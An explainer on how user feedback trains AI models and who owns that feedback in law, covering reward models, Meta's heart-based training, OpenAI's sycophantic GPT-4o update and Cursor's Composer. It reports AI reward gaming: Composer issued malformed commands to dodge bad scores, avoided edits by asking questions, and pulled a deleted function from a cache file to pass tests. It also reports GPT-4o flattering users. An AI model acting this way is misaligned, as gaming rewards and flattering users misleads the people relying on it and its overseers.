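# Who owns and governs the feedback users give AI products

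## What user feedback is and how it trains a model

"User feedback" is the everyday name for alignment signals, which are whatever users do in an AI product that the developer treats as evidence of how the model should behave. For example, users press a thumbs-down, choose between two drafts, write back that an answer is wrong, or delete a suggestion and type their own. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep records of some of this behavior and may train later versions of their models on them.

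*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found a way to give feedback in 32 of them. Users usually give a thumbs up or down, and can often then choose from a list of reasons or write a comment. Users supply these judgments, but the company stores them, interprets them and decides how much they count. Disputes over who owns or governs feedback start from this division of roles.

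### One correction, from the chat window to the next model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a database command that deletes inactive accounts. The chatbot's command leaves out the condition that limits it to inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. The user presses thumbs-down and writes that the command must apply only to inactive accounts. The error comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which tests whether feedback helps a model repair faults like this one, planted in sound answers. It is a convenient example because the correction is right for anyone who asks the same question.

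When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company can store the whole conversation along with the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing either thumb stores the entire conversation for up to five years. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback, and may then train models on it. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation attached to a rating even if the user has otherwise opted out. It can also be unclear what a rating refers to. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the text just generated or the feature as a whole.

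The developer then filters what it has recorded, partly to protect privacy. OpenAI (2025) describes a tool, Privacy Filter, that finds and masks personal details such as names and phone numbers in training data. Deciding which corrections should change the model for everybody is harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one model to pick out feedback in real chats and another to judge whether each piece should apply to all future users with the same question. The database correction should pass this test. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback should not pass, because it reflects the user's needs rather than a fault in the recipe. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 verdicts.

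Filters meant to clean training data can also distort training. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, at first threw out every example in which its coding agent Composer issued a malformed command to a tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer then began to produce malformed commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

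A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which it uses to predict the next word in a text. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights over a very large amount of text until the predictions are good. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that completes "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" more or less at random before training, and with "right", "around" or "back" afterwards.

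Post-training follows, and it sets the model's manner, helpfulness and limits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and each answer receives a score, called the reward signal. The training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

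Users can't rate every answer a model produces, and their written complaints don't come with scores. The common solution is a reward model, a second model that learns from past judgments to predict how people would rate a new output. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta from the heart reactions that people leave in the Meta AI chatbot. They labeled an answer 1 if the user had put a heart on it and 0 if not, collected a million such examples, and trained a model to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the training set. A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, so one user's click can affect the answers given in other conversations.

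It is also possible to do without a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, rerun the conversation with the user's follow-up message added, and check how the probability of each word in the original answer changes. In their example a user wants YES or NO to the question whether water is wet, receives "YES, water is wet", and objects that the answer should have been YES or NO only. The signal for each word is:

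log [ P(word, given the conversation and the complaint) ÷ P(word, given the conversation alone) ]

In a hypothetical case where the probability of "water" dropped from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal would be about −2.3, and training would make that word less likely in that place. "YES" would stay as likely or become more likely. This method uses the wording of the complaint to locate the fault, whereas a thumbs-down marks the whole answer as bad.

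Training then uses the scores to update the model's weights. Meta's program generated four candidate answers for each prompt and trained on the one it selected by score. It repeated this for about 10,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. One correction has little effect in a run of that size, and the Composer team describes its own signal as noisy and in need of large batches. No one could find the database correction by inspecting the finished model, because all that remains of it is tiny changes to weights that a great many other examples also changed.

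Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it through question sets and safety evaluations, and expert staff try it by hand. A small number of users then receive it in an A/B test, which compares versions in live use, drawing on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. User feedback can therefore influence both the training and the decision to release. Cursor checks each new Composer version against its own coding tests and can complete the whole cycle in about five hours. The updated model then goes out to users, whose reactions start the next round.

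### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-down, a written correction, or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgment that the developer infers from behavior, such as when the user keeps an edit, copies a paragraph, rephrases the request, or leaves. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, similarly separate ratings and corrections from clicks, skips and time spent. But Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the word for all the feedback that users write into a chat, including outright corrections and "Great job!" Heart reactions and written corrections belong with explicit feedback because the people who give them mean to pass judgment.

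Feedback also differs from a prompt, which tells the model what to do before it acts, but one message can be both. Liu and colleagues give the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which makes a new request and also suggests that the plot fell short. This overlap makes feedback hard to count. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which an automated search found feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, under 4%. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations from a similar source turn by turn and marked feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Their sample was tiny and included only conversations that continued past the first exchange, so the true rate is surely much lower. But the automated figure is probably too low, because when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, look for feedback in the conversations they had read, it found only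 35.9% of what the human readers had marked.

Implicit feedback, such as clicks, copies and skips, is more plentiful than explicit feedback but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two difficulties. First, there are no definite negatives, since a user who does not copy an answer may have disliked it or may just have read it. Second, some kinds of answers attract more reactions than others regardless of quality. For example, people copy blocks of code more often than a few words of sympathy. Meta's heart labels have the first problem, because a 0 covers both dislike and no reaction.

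Deliberate praise can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found users applauding a model for going along with harmful requests.

Feedback can also come from behavior that users don't intend as a judgment. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers and used their webcams to track where they looked while reading answers. A reward model predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy when it had this data, up from 55% with the text alone.

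### Web text, paid ratings, memory and written rules

User feedback is a reaction to something a particular model produced, and developers use it mainly in post-training. It is easy to confuse with other material that shapes a model, the most familiar being text scraped from the web. People wrote that text for other people to read, usually with no model in mind, and developers use it chiefly to teach models to predict words.

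Paid annotators also rate answers, and OpenAI's list of training data sources puts what users and human trainers provide under one heading. An annotator is paid to apply the company's guidelines to answers the company selected, while a user judges help with their own task by their own standards. Han and colleagues wanted to use hearts because annotators' judgments may not match what everyday users care about, but they still relied on annotators for their measures of helpfulness and safety.

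Memory changes the product for one person without changing the model's weights. If the user who wanted a vegan recipe has ChatGPT's memory switched on, later recipes may come out vegan for that user and stay the same for everyone else. However, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may also use chats and remembered details from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

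Finally, a company can write a model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. User feedback, however much there is, changes this document only if the company chooses to amend it. In training, OpenAI considers both whether an answer fits the Model Spec and whether users like it.

### How Cursor turns a keypress into a reward

Cursor Tab, the autocomplete feature in Cursor's editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing.

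Call the chance of acceptance p. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, showing it gives an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0 for showing nothing. At a 10% chance, the average reward is -0.15. The average is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model trained to increase its reward will tend to show suggestions in those cases and otherwise show nothing.

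Cursor's engineers, not the programmers using it, chose the 25% threshold and then set rewards to produce it. For any threshold t, a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection averages p − t, where p is the probability of acceptance. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would have set the threshold at 50%, and the same keypresses would have trained an autocomplete that makes fewer suggestions. The 25% threshold treats one accepted suggestion as worth three rejected ones, which is a view about how much interruption a programmer should put up with. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

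### Several signals in one total

A chatbot's developer rarely rewards user approval alone. OpenAI asks whether answers are correct, helpful, in line with the Model Spec, safe and liked by users, and it acknowledges that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape how the model ends up behaving. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

Total reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × fit with written rules + w₃ × safety + w₄ × user approval

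Each term is a score for one answer, and each w is a number that the developer sets. (These are not the weights inside the model, which training adjusts.)

Han and colleagues published the weights they used. They trained three versions of a model, with the weight on helpfulness fixed at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. An example with invented scores shows what changing the weight on hearts can do. Answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for approval. Answer B, which is warmer and a little less useful, scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6.

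| Weight on user approval | Total for answer A | Total for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Answer B scores higher than answer A once the weight on approval scores passes 0.175, even though no user has changed their mind about either answer. The scale of each score also matters, since doubling all the approval scores has the same effect as doubling their weight.

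The developer also chooses which signal counts as approval. Meta's team compared hearts with thumbs and preferred hearts, partly because they correlated more strongly with users returning. A ten-percentage-point rise in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Meta's training also departed from the plain formula by having each reward model score answers to its own set of prompts. The weights therefore determined how strongly training favored each goal across the whole run, and no single answer had to score well on all three.

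## How much user feedback changes a model, and who sets its weight

Han and colleagues tested all three of Meta's weights on live users, randomly assigning users to one of three versions that each answered at least a million prompts. Compared with no weight on hearts, the share of answers that received one rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers, up from 1,000. The 9.7% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

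The extra hearts seem to have come mainly from a change of tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety scores fell too. Training also made farewells more common, because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.8% at the highest weight, and in some conversations every answer from that version included a goodbye.

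This is the best public evidence of the weight's effect, because the three versions differed only in that weight. The live test counted only hearts, so it can't show whether people got better answers. The drop in helpfulness scores suggests that some people got worse answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

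The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If reward signals are combined in a weighted sum, adding a new one can reduce the influence of the others even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight the ratings received.

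Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tested for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later said this was "the wrong call".

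User approval therefore counted twice, once as a reward in training and again as a reason to release the resulting model. This made the A/B test a poor check on the new reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, they'll probably also prefer a model that has learned to agree with them more.

Feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout watching early usage and internal signals, including user reports, and by Sunday it was clear something had gone wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

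OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It is still unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report comparing the update with a version trained without that reward.

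### Cursor's autocomplete and coding agent

Cursor's results are more encouraging. The autocomplete model that Jackson and colleagues trained on accepted and rejected suggestions makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and they would again accept about 25, so unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. The gain was fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was designed to produce.

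Composer, the coding agent, has a harder job, since it edits whole projects and runs commands. In 2026 Cursor began to train it on users' reactions as well, using the five-hour cycle described earlier. Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
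| Delay | −10.3% |

These modest improvements could add up if each new version brought another, but Cursor has not published a running total, sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor turns into rewards, so they mostly show that training changed what it targeted. Still, an edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence of quality than a heart, because the programmer has to keep working with the code.

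Composer also gamed its reward in two ways. First, it issued the malformed commands described above, which kept likely failures out of the training data. Second, it began to ask clarifying questions where an edit looked risky, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse option. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward.

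Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with when real people are involved. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, while a programmer who needs working code will object. This is plausible for code, where a failed command is usually obvious, but less convincing for conversation, since the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in the A/B test liked it.

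### Whether complaints make good training data

Companies publish few details of their own experiments, so academic researchers have mostly used public collections of chats. One of these, WildChat, contains conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT models. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from users' complaints in these chats.

Liu and colleagues found them noisy. They took requests where the user had complained about the answer and had GPT-4o-mini write a new one. In one condition it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on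 WildBench, which consists of longer and harder requests from real users. The scores for the WildChat data were:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

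Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the hard ones, where Mistral's score dropped by 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the fault lies in the grading. They took 1,000 real chat complaints that had passed the filter described earlier and had two models revise the criticized answers, both with and without seeing the complaint. A third model judged whether each revision resolved the issue. Seeing the complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

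The team then selected the cases where only the revision informed by the complaint had resolved the issue. An automated judge compared both revisions, given the user's request but not the complaint. It chose the repaired answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the rest, it declared a tie or chose the answer that still had the fault. Revisions made without feedback tended to improve style, which seems to have influenced the judge. If graders often make this mistake, studies that rely on them will underestimate how much feedback helps.

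These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. First, the models revised their answers with the complaint in their input, without any training. A model that fixes a fault after a user points it out is following an instruction, which doesn't show that training on the complaint would help the next user. Second, an AI judge decided whether issues were resolved, and people who checked its verdicts on real chats agreed with it poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both the rise from 70% to 89% and the 34% figure depend on the judge's verdicts.

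The results on planted faults are sturdier, because the correct answer is known and kappa was 0.81. They also show how much depends on the kind of feedback:

| What the model was told | Faults fixed, larger model | Faults fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

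Saying only that something is wrong, the closest of these to a thumbs-down, produced about a third of the benefit of a full correction.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A complaint often contains real information about the answer it concerns, as the planted faults show, but training on complaints in bulk can still make a model worse at other people's requests, as it did on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to hold in training too, but they have not tested it. A fair test would train a model on complaints that passed their filter and have people check the specific points users had complained about.

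Other teams have trained on user reactions with better results. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from 186,000 reactions in WildChat, sorted from outright rejection to outright satisfaction. Training Llama 3.1 8B with it raised that model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM, an established reward model. They also found that, for the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. This suggests that a company gains more from feedback spread across many people than from a lot of feedback from a few.

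*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies almost entirely on user complaints, because 12% of the conversations in its data showed dissatisfaction and only 5% showed satisfaction. The method pairs each answer that drew a complaint with a new answer from the model being trained, and treats the new answer as the better one. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. However, judges tend to favor long answers, and the win rate corrected for length rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%.

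Wang and colleagues also ran their method on a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, had judged the answers. Their 14-billion-parameter model started at 55.1 on WildBench and reached 59.3 with GPT-4's judgments and 58.4 with users' complaints. GPT-4's judgments worked about as well as users' complaints, so much of the gain seems to come from the training method.

### Decisions between a click and a changed model

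Small decisions about the data can matter as much as its quantity. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learns to score refusals lower. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find such cases and override the users' judgments, which changed 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. In tests on harmful requests, the smaller of their two reward models then scored the proper refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the change. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the chatbot should answer, fell from 97% to 72%.

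Meta's team handled the same problem differently. They tried filtering out the unsafe examples, saw only a marginal improvement, and left the data as it was, relying on the separate safety reward to compensate for those examples.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as negative feedback. When a user asks for more detail about the second step of an answer, Liu and colleagues would classify the message as negative because it requests missing information. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement and count it as positive. The same message could therefore change a model in opposite ways, depending on who prepared the data.

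At least five decisions come between a user's reaction and a changed model. The table gives one example of each and lists what users could do about it.

| Decision | Who made it in one case | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Meta's researchers chose hearts over thumbs | React or stay silent |
| What to keep | Cursor's staff discarded malformed commands, then put them back | Use any data settings on offer |
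| How to interpret it | Peng and colleagues counted follow-up questions as positive | Explain in writing what they meant |
| How much weight to give it | Meta's researchers tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 | Nothing |
| Whether to ship the result | OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | React in the A/B test or complain afterwards |

Two developers can reasonably choose different thresholds for showing a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival autocomplete tool, hid suggestions that scored below 15%. They guess that the score was an estimated chance of acceptance. If so, Copilot would have shown many suggestions that the 25% threshold in Cursor's example would hide.

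The people making these decisions can also change. Semafor reported on Elon Musk's $60 billion acquisition of Cursor and expected Cursor's large store of data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on coding. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using the two companies' "combined data", but did not say whether that data includes users' reactions. If it does, programmers who rejected a suggestion in Cursor's editor may have helped train a model for a company they had never dealt with.

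### Tests, AI graders and written rules

Developers also have sources of reward other than user feedback, and training for coding now relies heavily on them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for correct and concise code. Staff added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. They also penalized wasted effort, more steeply on easy tasks than on hard ones. Cursor could therefore address problems users might have complained about without waiting for the complaints.

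For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and Cursor grades the result with the program's existing tests. Cursor also inserts short hints where the model made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after the model calls one that doesn't exist. It then trains the model toward what it would have done with the hint. This resembles the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues described earlier, but uses a hint from the company instead of a complaint from the user.

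Models can also game automatic tests. In one of the rebuilding tasks, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. So the gaming seen with hearts and edits is a general problem with rewards, and replacing user feedback with tests doesn't remove it.

It is harder to replace users with written rules, because someone still has to check whether the model follows them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but the rule made little difference because none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. An AI grader could do this checking, but results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that graders are less reliable on the faults where users are most useful. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge pairs of answers in which only one had a planted fault repaired. The model chose the repaired answer 87.7% of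 the time when it could fix the fault unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it.

However, the stronger model needed less help. A full correction raised its success on planted faults by 9 percentage points, compared with 32 for the weaker model. As models improve, users will probably have fewer plain errors to point out, but their reactions may remain useful for matters of taste and purpose, such as how often to interrupt or how much detail to give. Cursor says it trains on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

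No public experiment has compared versions of a leading model trained with and without user feedback, keeping everything else the same and using independent judges. Meta's experiment comes closest, but it used only one kind of reaction and measured success by whether users gave more of that reaction. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how much of a chatbot's behavior comes from its users' reactions. It is also unknown how a model would change if a tenth of the people who rate answers stopped, or if everyone else started. That question may matter more, because Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and note that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

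## Who owns the feedback in law

Developers can discard a user's reaction, reinterpret it or change its weight without asking, partly because users agree to this in the product's terms. The company still doesn't own the feedback in the way that someone owns a bicycle. Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights, and different people can hold different rights over the same thing. A tenant, for example, can live in a flat and keep strangers out, but cannot sell it. Six such rights matter for feedback, and users and companies usually hold them like this:

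| Right | What the user has | What the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Can reuse their own words | Can use the feedback for almost any purpose |
| Exclude others | Only for text original enough for copyright | Can keep its records and models secret |
| Transfer | Can license their own text to others | Can often pass its rights to a buyer of the business |
| Earn income | No share of the company's revenue | Keeps what it earns |
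| Inspect | Can request their personal data in some places | Sees everything it has stored |
| Delete | Can sometimes have the stored record erased | Decides how long to keep the rest |

Companies get most of their rights over feedback from contracts and from storing the data on their own servers. Users' rights come from copyright, which covers little feedback, and from data protection law, which covers much more but gives them no share of the profits.

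### The feedback license

A feedback license is the clause in a product's terms that lets the company use feedback, usually without payment. A separate clause covers ordinary content, meaning what users type and what the model writes back. The two clauses differ from each other in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok.

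| Company | Feedback | Ordinary content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May use it "without restriction or compensation" | User keeps inputs and owns outputs; OpenAI may train on both unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic | May use it "however we choose", without payment | Much the same, but an opt-out doesn't cover feedback or chats flagged for safety review |
| SpaceXSI | Users "assign to us all rights" | User keeps ownership but grants a permanent license; a setting controls training |

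None of the three feedback clauses offers an opt-out. Anthropic's terms count a rating and the conversation stored with it as feedback, so clicking thumbs up or down moves the whole conversation from a clause with an opt-out to one without. OpenAI's terms don't define "feedback", so it is unclear which clause applies when a user who has opted out tells the model that a command must apply only to inactive accounts. That message is both feedback in the everyday sense and ordinary content.

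SpaceXSI asks users to assign it the rights to their feedback, which goes further than a license. Under a license, the feedback still belongs to the user, who can post the same suggestion on a forum or send it to a rival. An assignment transfers the rights to the company, which could in principle object if the user reused the wording. SpaceXSI also claims sole ownership of "Usage Data", which probably includes clicks and skips. The copyright assignment might not be enforceable against every user, because US law requires a signed document to transfer copyright. A federal appeals court accepted in 2013 that clicking to agree can be enough, but SpaceXSI's terms also apply to people who use the service without clicking to agree.

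Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users must also cover the company's losses from claims over their feedback, which could matter if someone pastes another author's text into a correction. Under its terms for schools, Anthropic instead uses feedback "at its own risk".

Business customers sometimes get better terms. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, excludes customers' confidential information, including their code, from the feedback license in its *Master Services Agreement*. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content by default, but ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, points out that OpenAI's right to "use and exploit" their feedback is separate and broader.

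### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright protects original expression, which under US law requires at least a little creativity. A thumbs-down has none, but a written correction can qualify if the user makes enough choices about wording. The database correction described earlier probably wouldn't qualify, because there are few ways to write that a command should apply only to inactive accounts.

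Even when a correction qualifies for copyright, the law doesn't protect most of what a developer wants from it. Copyright covers the wording, and anyone may use the idea. A developer needs only the idea to teach a model to add the missing condition, and its staff could restate the point in their own words. The user has also already licensed the text to the company, so the copyright is mainly useful against other people who copy it.

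Trade secret law suits the company much better. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A private store of a million ratings fits this description, as does a reward model trained on them. The company can sue someone who steals either one, but it can't stop a competitor from collecting its own ratings. In the EU, a company that invests substantially in collecting existing data may also have a database right.

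This protection belongs to whoever controls the pool, not to the people who supplied the ratings. Some of those people may lose their own secrets. For example, an engineer who explains an unpublished technique in a correction has disclosed it to a company that may use it freely, unless a business agreement keeps it confidential.

### Access, erasure and portability

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, regardless of who stores it. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. By the same reasoning, a rating linked to an account is personal data about the user who gave it.

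The right of access lets that user ask for a copy of their ratings and conversations, and for an explanation of what the company uses them for. The right to erasure applies only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data or the user has withdrawn the consent it relied on. The right to portability lets the user receive their data in a machine-readable form and take it elsewhere, for example to a data cooperative. It covers only data that the user provided, and only where the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. European regulators count activity logs as data the user provided, but not the conclusions a company draws from them. A user might therefore be able to export a year of thumbs-downs, but not a reward model's predictions of what they would like.

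Privacy measures can make these rights harder to use. Anthropic unlinks feedback from user IDs and doesn't combine it with the same person's other conversations, which protects the user from curious staff. But if a company can no longer tell whose record it has, the GDPR doesn't oblige it to find out just to answer a request. The user would have to supply details that identify the conversation.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, although California and some other states give residents similar rights.

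### Four pieces of feedback

A user who gives a thumbs-down has no copyright in it and nothing to sell. The company can use the rating under the feedback license, usually together with the conversation. In Europe the user can ask to see the record and may be able to have it erased, at least while the company can connect it to them.

Users have the most rights over their feedback when they rewrite a model's paragraph. The US Copyright Office's view is that text written by a model has no copyright, but that people can hold copyright in the creative changes they make to it. The user can publish the new paragraph or sell it to a magazine. They have less freedom to sell it to another AI developer. The model's paragraph and the user's improvement would be useful training data as a pair, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms contain a similar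 ban. These terms can prevent a user who owns both paragraphs from offering the pair to the buyers most likely to want it.

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which predate the new name, the company assigns its rights in suggestions to the user, so a programmer who rejects a suggested line of code still holds whatever rights exist in it. Anysphere may not train on that line, or on the code around it, without the programmer's explicit agreement.

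The record of the rejection itself is probably "Usage Data", which Anysphere may use to improve its service without that agreement. But a model learns very little from a rejection if its developer can't also use the rejected line. The programmer's control over the code therefore gives them some control over the feedback, which they exercise through a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, the company may store and train on "editor actions" as well as code, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

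The company holds nearly every right in a reward model trained on a million pieces of user feedback. Anysphere's business agreement, for example, lists machine learning models and training datasets among its intellectual property. Contributors can't inspect the reward model, license it or claim part of what it earns, and a user who has a rating erased doesn't gain a claim to a model trained on it. The company can sell the model along with the business. OpenAI's terms, for instance, let OpenAI pass its rights to a successor but forbid users to transfer theirs.

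### What deletion can reach

Once a company deletes a rating, it can no longer use it in new training runs, but models already trained on it are harder to change. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tells users that it may keep using a model after deleting the data that trained it.

The only sure way to remove a record's influence is to retrain without it. For feedback, this could mean retraining the reward model and then the chatbot that learned from its scores. Machine unlearning methods adjust the finished weights instead, which takes less computing, but it is hard to verify that they have removed everything. Few companies would retrain a large model over one rating, and the user would probably notice no difference if they did.

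Keeping a model trained on a user's thumbs-down does the user little harm, because a rating contains no text for the model to repeat. It is more serious if the feedback was a rewritten paragraph that includes someone's address, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

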